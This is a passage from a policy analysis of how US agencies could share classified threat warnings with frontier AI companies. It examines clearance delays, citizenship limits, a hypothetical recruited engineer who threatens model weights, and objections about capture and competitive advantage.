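| Staff who aren't US citizens | Not published, probably few | Not published | Not published | Not published, probably many among researchers |
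| Foreign investment | Some foreign-owned utilities | Foreign shareholders are common | A German company controls T-Mobile | Foreign funds, and public shareholders at Anthropic |
| What attackers want | Mainly the ability to cause blackouts | Disruption, money and data | Mainly calls, texts and wiretap records | Mainly model weights and research |
| Time to act on a warning | Often months, if intruders are lying in wait | Minutes in an attack on a website, longer for espionage | Months, since spies want to stay | Until the weights have been copied |

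The biggest difference between AI companies and the others is that AI companies have no sector agency. The White House's June memorandum divides responsibility for forming partnerships among four officials and leaves out DHS and the FBI. The NSA's director is to work through that agency's AI Security Center, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). However, Government Executive (2026) reports that the memorandum tells the FBI and other agencies to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies, mainly so that officials can get new models sooner. An AI company therefore has several possible sponsors, but none is permanently responsible for nominating its staff for clearances, as the Treasury's infrastructure office is for bank staff.

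The small number of AI companies is an advantage for them. The Frontier Model Forum had six members when CSET described it, so one official could know every security chief by name, which would be impossible with 3,000 utilities.

AI companies most resemble the telecommunications carriers in what attackers want from them. Spies wanted the carriers' data and needed the networks to keep running, and a spy at an AI company would also prefer to go unnoticed. The carriers are the least encouraging of the three precedents, because they had good access to classified information and the Salt Typhoon hackers still got in. Theft of a model is also harder to repair than a blackout, because a utility can restore power but an AI company can't take back copied weights.

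Foreign investment in an AI company need not prevent its employees from getting clearances, because it affects only the company's own clearance, called a facility clearance. DHS could clear the company's security chief regardless of who owns the company. A facility clearance does involve an ownership review, but that review may soon be quick. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most background investigations, aims to finish facility clearances and ownership reviews within 14 days in 90 percent of cases. It plans to have the new computer system for this work fully running by the end of fiscal 2027.

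A company with a facility clearance must keep its ownership details current. The Information Security Oversight Office's *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report* (2026) records that industry asked for more time to report changes than the current "strict 30-day window". Complying could be awkward for a newly listed company such as Anthropic, whose shareholders can change every day.

### How many AI staff could hold a clearance?

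Only US citizens can normally get a clearance, and no frontier AI company appears to publish the share of its staff who are citizens. The available figures describe wider groups:

- More than half of the people who earned US doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics from 2015 through 2017 were foreign nationals, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.
- Workers of foreign origin held about 70 percent of Silicon Valley's "creative computer occupations" between 2005 and 2009, up from about 15 percent in 1980. Lawfare takes these figures from a Bureau of Labor Statistics analysis.
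- Nearly a thousand workers with approved H-1B visas, which are for skilled foreign employees, had AI jobs, by the estimate in the Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*. The group puts the number of AI jobs in the United States at 50,000 to 200,000.

The last figure would make H-1B holders only 0.5 to 2 percent of AI workers, which seems to contradict the other two. But it leaves out permanent residents and people on other visas, who can't normally get clearances either. The Silicon Valley figure overstates the share of workers who can't normally be cleared, since it includes immigrants who have become citizens. It is also more than 15 years old. Some of the doctoral graduates will have become citizens or left the country.

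LawAI, a legal research institute, writes in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that limiting clearances to citizens excludes a "significant portion" of the AI experts in America. The evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate. LawAI adds that the rules on past drug use may disqualify or discourage others, especially in places like Silicon Valley.

These limits would still let a company find a few people to clear, but they could easily keep it from clearing the right ones. If the engineer who designed its storage for model weights is Canadian, the government will have to brief someone who knows the system less well.

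### How long a clearance takes in 2026

Published waiting times differ because agencies measure different parts of the process and sometimes leave out the slowest cases. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, a job-board article, counts five such measures. The main recent figures are:

| Measure | Top Secret | Secret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense industry applicants, latest average for all cases | 243 days | 197 days | ClearanceJobs |
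| Defense industry applicants, fastest 90 percent, first quarter of fiscal 2026 | 227 days | 156 days | ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) |
| Whole government, first quarter of fiscal 2026 | 205 days | 92 days, revised from 104 | Jones |
| Investigation stage only, third quarter of fiscal 2026 | 60 days | 40 days | Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) |

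The 243-day average is probably the best starting point for an AI company because it includes the slow cases. The earlier 227-day figure left those cases out, so the difference doesn't prove that waits have grown. A Top Secret clearance with SCI access can take longer still. LawAI puts it at six months to over a year.

In an average Top Secret case, officials take 20 days to start the process, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide, so more than half of the wait comes after the investigation. The last stage might take a different length of time for AI company staff sponsored by DHS, since DHS makes its own clearance decisions.

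The government misses its own targets for processing security clearances. The fastest 90 percent of initial Top Secret cases took an average of 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. That figure comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which also found that the average time for these cases rose from fiscal 2022 to 2025.

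Investigations have since become faster, but the number of pending cases rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, according to the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reforms, so waits may grow again. All these numbers are somewhat uncertain, because GAO found in a separate review that more than 60 percent of the clearance data it examined was unreliable.

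### Five predictions

| Prediction | Support | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Each AI company will have only a small group cleared to hear about threats to it | Strong | An agency clears dozens of people at one company just for threat briefings |
| Companies without a committed sponsor will face longer delays | Moderate | A company that no agency has taken on gets clearances quickly |
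| Most warnings that engineers can use will arrive unclassified | Strong for hacking, weak for spies among the staff | Agencies regularly send classified indicators that companies load into their own tools |
| Joint technical work will add more than occasional briefings | Moderate | Companies that only attend briefings find intruders just as quickly |
| A serious incident will widen access | Weak | Officials respond to a theft mainly with restrictions |

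The safest prediction is that only a small group at an AI company will hold clearances, because even after 18 years of the program, DHS had fewer than 2,000 active clearances across the private sector. Need-to-know rules limit the group in the same way, and citizenship requirements limit it further.

A shortage of places in the program would be a poor explanation. Clearing ten people at each of six companies would take 60 clearances, about a fifth of the number DHS authorized in an average year between 2019 and 2024.

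A sponsor's commitment affects how soon an application starts and sometimes whether a shortcut is available, like the FBI's one-day clearances for bankers. But a sponsor has less control over how long the application then waits in the queue, as McCurdy of the gas association found at the Energy Department. An AI company with an enthusiastic sponsor can still expect to wait months. CISA itself had about 250 prospective employees awaiting clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). That is almost as many people as DHS cleared in the entire private sector in 2023.

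The prediction about unclassified warnings fits what the inspectors general found, since most of the agencies they reviewed shared no classified indicators with companies in 2024. Engineers without clearances, who are probably even more common at AI companies, couldn't have received classified indicators anyway. But unclassified warnings aren't necessarily useful. In a 2019 survey cited by Mitch and colleagues at RAND, at most 18 percent of security practitioners named a government sharing program as their main source of threat information. AI companies may get more day-to-day warnings from security vendors and from each other than from any agency.

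The main evidence for joint technical work is the banks' espionage pilot and the electricity industry's early detection of Volt Typhoon. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the matter, and nobody has directly compared joint work with briefings.

AI companies have an extra reason to work jointly with the government on security. Much of their security is new to the government too, so officials sometimes have no detailed guidance to share. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 recommended measures for protecting model weights with existing standards and found that several, such as monitoring how staff and software interact with the weights, had no detailed standard.

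Past crises tended to bring companies closer to the government, as the attacks on bank websites did and the invasion of Ukraine may have done. The AI industry's recent crisis had the opposite effect. The June order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models targeted foreign nationals, including the company's employees, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. That dispute was about a possible way around a model's safeguards, so it is only a partial guide to how officials would react to a theft. Still, an agency that learned of a spy at an AI company might restrict the company's staff before it considered briefing them.

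### A warning about a recruited engineer

Suppose a CIA source reports that a foreign intelligence officer, posing as a recruiter for a consulting firm, is paying an engineer at an American AI company for "industry advice". The engineer helps run the systems that store model weights. He may not know that the recruiter is an intelligence officer.

The first delay can occur before any report exists, because the source may mention the engineer only if someone thinks to ask. Mitch and colleagues recommend that the government review its National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which guides what the agencies collect, to make sure it ranks threats to AI companies appropriately.

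Suppose the CIA learns that an engineer at an AI company is in contact with a foreign intelligence officer. It passes the report to the FBI, which handles counterintelligence inside the United States. The FBI then has to choose between warning the company and watching the engineer. If it watches, it may identify the officer's other contacts and gather evidence for a prosecution, but the engineer has more time to copy something. Warning a utility about a hostile server seldom involves such a hard choice, because the utility can block the server without accusing anyone.

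If the FBI decides to warn the company, it needs someone it can lawfully tell. The security chief's ordinary Secret clearance is not enough, because the report is Top Secret and SCI. Applying for a higher clearance now would take eight months on average. The FBI might instead use its abbreviated procedure for short-term access, if its own rules and the CIA allow it. She would then go to a SCIF at an FBI office and learn the engineer's name.

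She now knows more than anyone else at the company but can do little with the information. She can't tell the chief executive, the lawyers or the engineer's manager unless they also have clearances and a need to know. With the FBI's agreement, she might reduce access to the weights for the engineer's whole team and describe the change as routine. Firing him would be harder because neither he nor the company's lawyers could see the evidence, and firing him that way would be a serious injustice if the source were wrong.

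A declassified version would let the lawyers and a few investigators work on the case without clearances. It could, for example, name the engineer and ask the company to review what he has copied since March. But if he heard about it, the foreign intelligence service might work out who had informed on its officer, so the CIA has good reason to refuse or delay.

Another version could leave out his name and describe how an unknown consulting firm offers generous fees and asks to move to a private messaging app. The FBI could send that version to every AI company, and employees of any nationality could recognize and report the approach. It would be more useful for warning the next target than for catching this engineer.

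A joint analysis center would help establish how far the campaign extends. Suppose one company's analyst finds that the same consulting firm wrote to four of the company's staff, and an analyst from another company finds a nearly identical letter under a different name. Together they notice that all the recipients work on storing weights. The government analysts can then look for other fronts of the same kind, and every company can search its email for them. The analysts don't need the engineer's name for this, and his employer's competitors shouldn't learn it.

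No center of this kind exists yet for AI companies. Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center that would stay separate from domestic law enforcement, so the FBI would have to run its investigations elsewhere and decide what to pass on to the center. That separation should make companies more willing to share information, but it adds another step in passing information along.

| Stage | Who may know | Who may act | Likely cause of delay |
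|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | CIA and FBI officers on the case | The FBI | Low priority for collection; the choice between watching and warning |
| Cleared security chief | She alone at the company | She may, within limits the FBI sets | Missing SCI access; permission from the CIA |
| Version naming the engineer | Her, the lawyers and a few investigators | The company | Risk to the source |
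| Version describing the approach | Staff at every AI company | Anyone who recognizes it | Rewriting and approval |
| Joint center | Cleared analysts, without the engineer's name | Every company, once the findings are declassified | Building the center; handovers to and from the FBI |

A company can shorten most of these delays before it receives any warning. If it already requires two people to approve each access to the weights, the engineer can't copy them alone while officials decide what to say.

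### Why network sensors would help little

The electricity industry's sensors look for contact with foreign hackers' servers, but an AI engineer recruited to pass on secrets doesn't need to contact them from work. He logs in with his own password, opens files his job requires, and talks to his client over dinner or on his own phone. If he describes a training method from memory, no data crosses the network.

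Sensors might help if an employee tried to send the model weights out, because the files are very large and a transfer to a known hostile server would stand out. But a careful thief would use an ordinary cloud service that the government has no reason to list as hostile. The company's own controls are better suited to this problem. Mitch and colleagues describe limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, enforced first in software and, at higher security levels, in hardware. These limits work the same way whether the thief is an employee or a hacker, and nobody needs a clearance to install them.

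Sensors would still be worth having against hackers who break in from outside, but they don't replace the human warning in a case like this one.

### Objections

AI companies probably don't need an apparatus on the scale of the banks' FS-ISAC. If there are only six or so companies, an official could telephone each security chief. But the security chiefs would still need clearances to hear anything secret, and separate calls would not have revealed that the consulting firm was approaching several companies. The weights may also pass through cloud providers and other suppliers, who would need warnings too, and no single agency is in charge yet.

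Another objection is that several of these companies already have cleared staff because they hold classified contracts. This does save time, and an employee cleared for contract work might be ready to hear a threat briefing months before a new applicant. Within the Defense Department, accepting someone who had already been vetted took about two days in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. One common obstacle, ClearanceJobs reports, is that an unresolved alert from the government's continuous checks can block a cleared person's move to a new program. The larger problem, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon illustrates, is that contracts depend on what the government wants to buy, regardless of which companies have technology that spies want to steal.

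Clearances might also favor the companies that already have them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that giving the government early access to models can give a company a lasting advantage over competitors, because being a trusted partner helps it win contracts. That argument is about access to models, but clearances could have a similar effect. A start-up without cleared staff might hear about a threat later than cleared rivals, and customers might treat those rivals' classified briefings as a sign of government approval.

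Security clearances could give some AI companies an advantage over their competitors. Agencies could limit this by choosing companies based on what a thief would gain by stealing from them, publishing the selection criteria, and sending declassified warnings to all AI companies. The advantage would probably be modest anyway, because briefings about spies don't improve a company's products.

RUSI's more serious worry, and the harder one to answer, is capture, meaning that the government could shape what companies offer because each must negotiate alone. A company that relies on an agency for warnings may hesitate to refuse it something else, such as looser limits on military use of its models. The banks and utilities had sector councils that could complain for all their members, and AI companies would be wise to ask for common terms through a similar body. A written rule that access to threat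 warnings doesn't depend on unrelated contracts would also help, though the agency would still decide who has a need to know.

Finally, clearances could shut international staff out of security decisions. This fear has some basis in recent events. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report that, before the June executive order, administration officials considered barring foreign employees of US companies from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. If only cleared Americans are told why a rule is changing, they may end up making the rule alone, and a foreign researcher who thinks it is foolish can't challenge the evidence because she isn't allowed to see it.

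A company can reduce this problem by having the cleared group advise rather than decide. The security chief reports that she has reason to recommend tighter access to the weights, and the usual managers, of whatever nationality, decide how to tighten it without stopping research. She should also press for a declassified reason whenever a measure affects particular people. In the engineer's case she may not get one for months, and until then nobody else at the company can check the decisions a few Americans make about their colleague.
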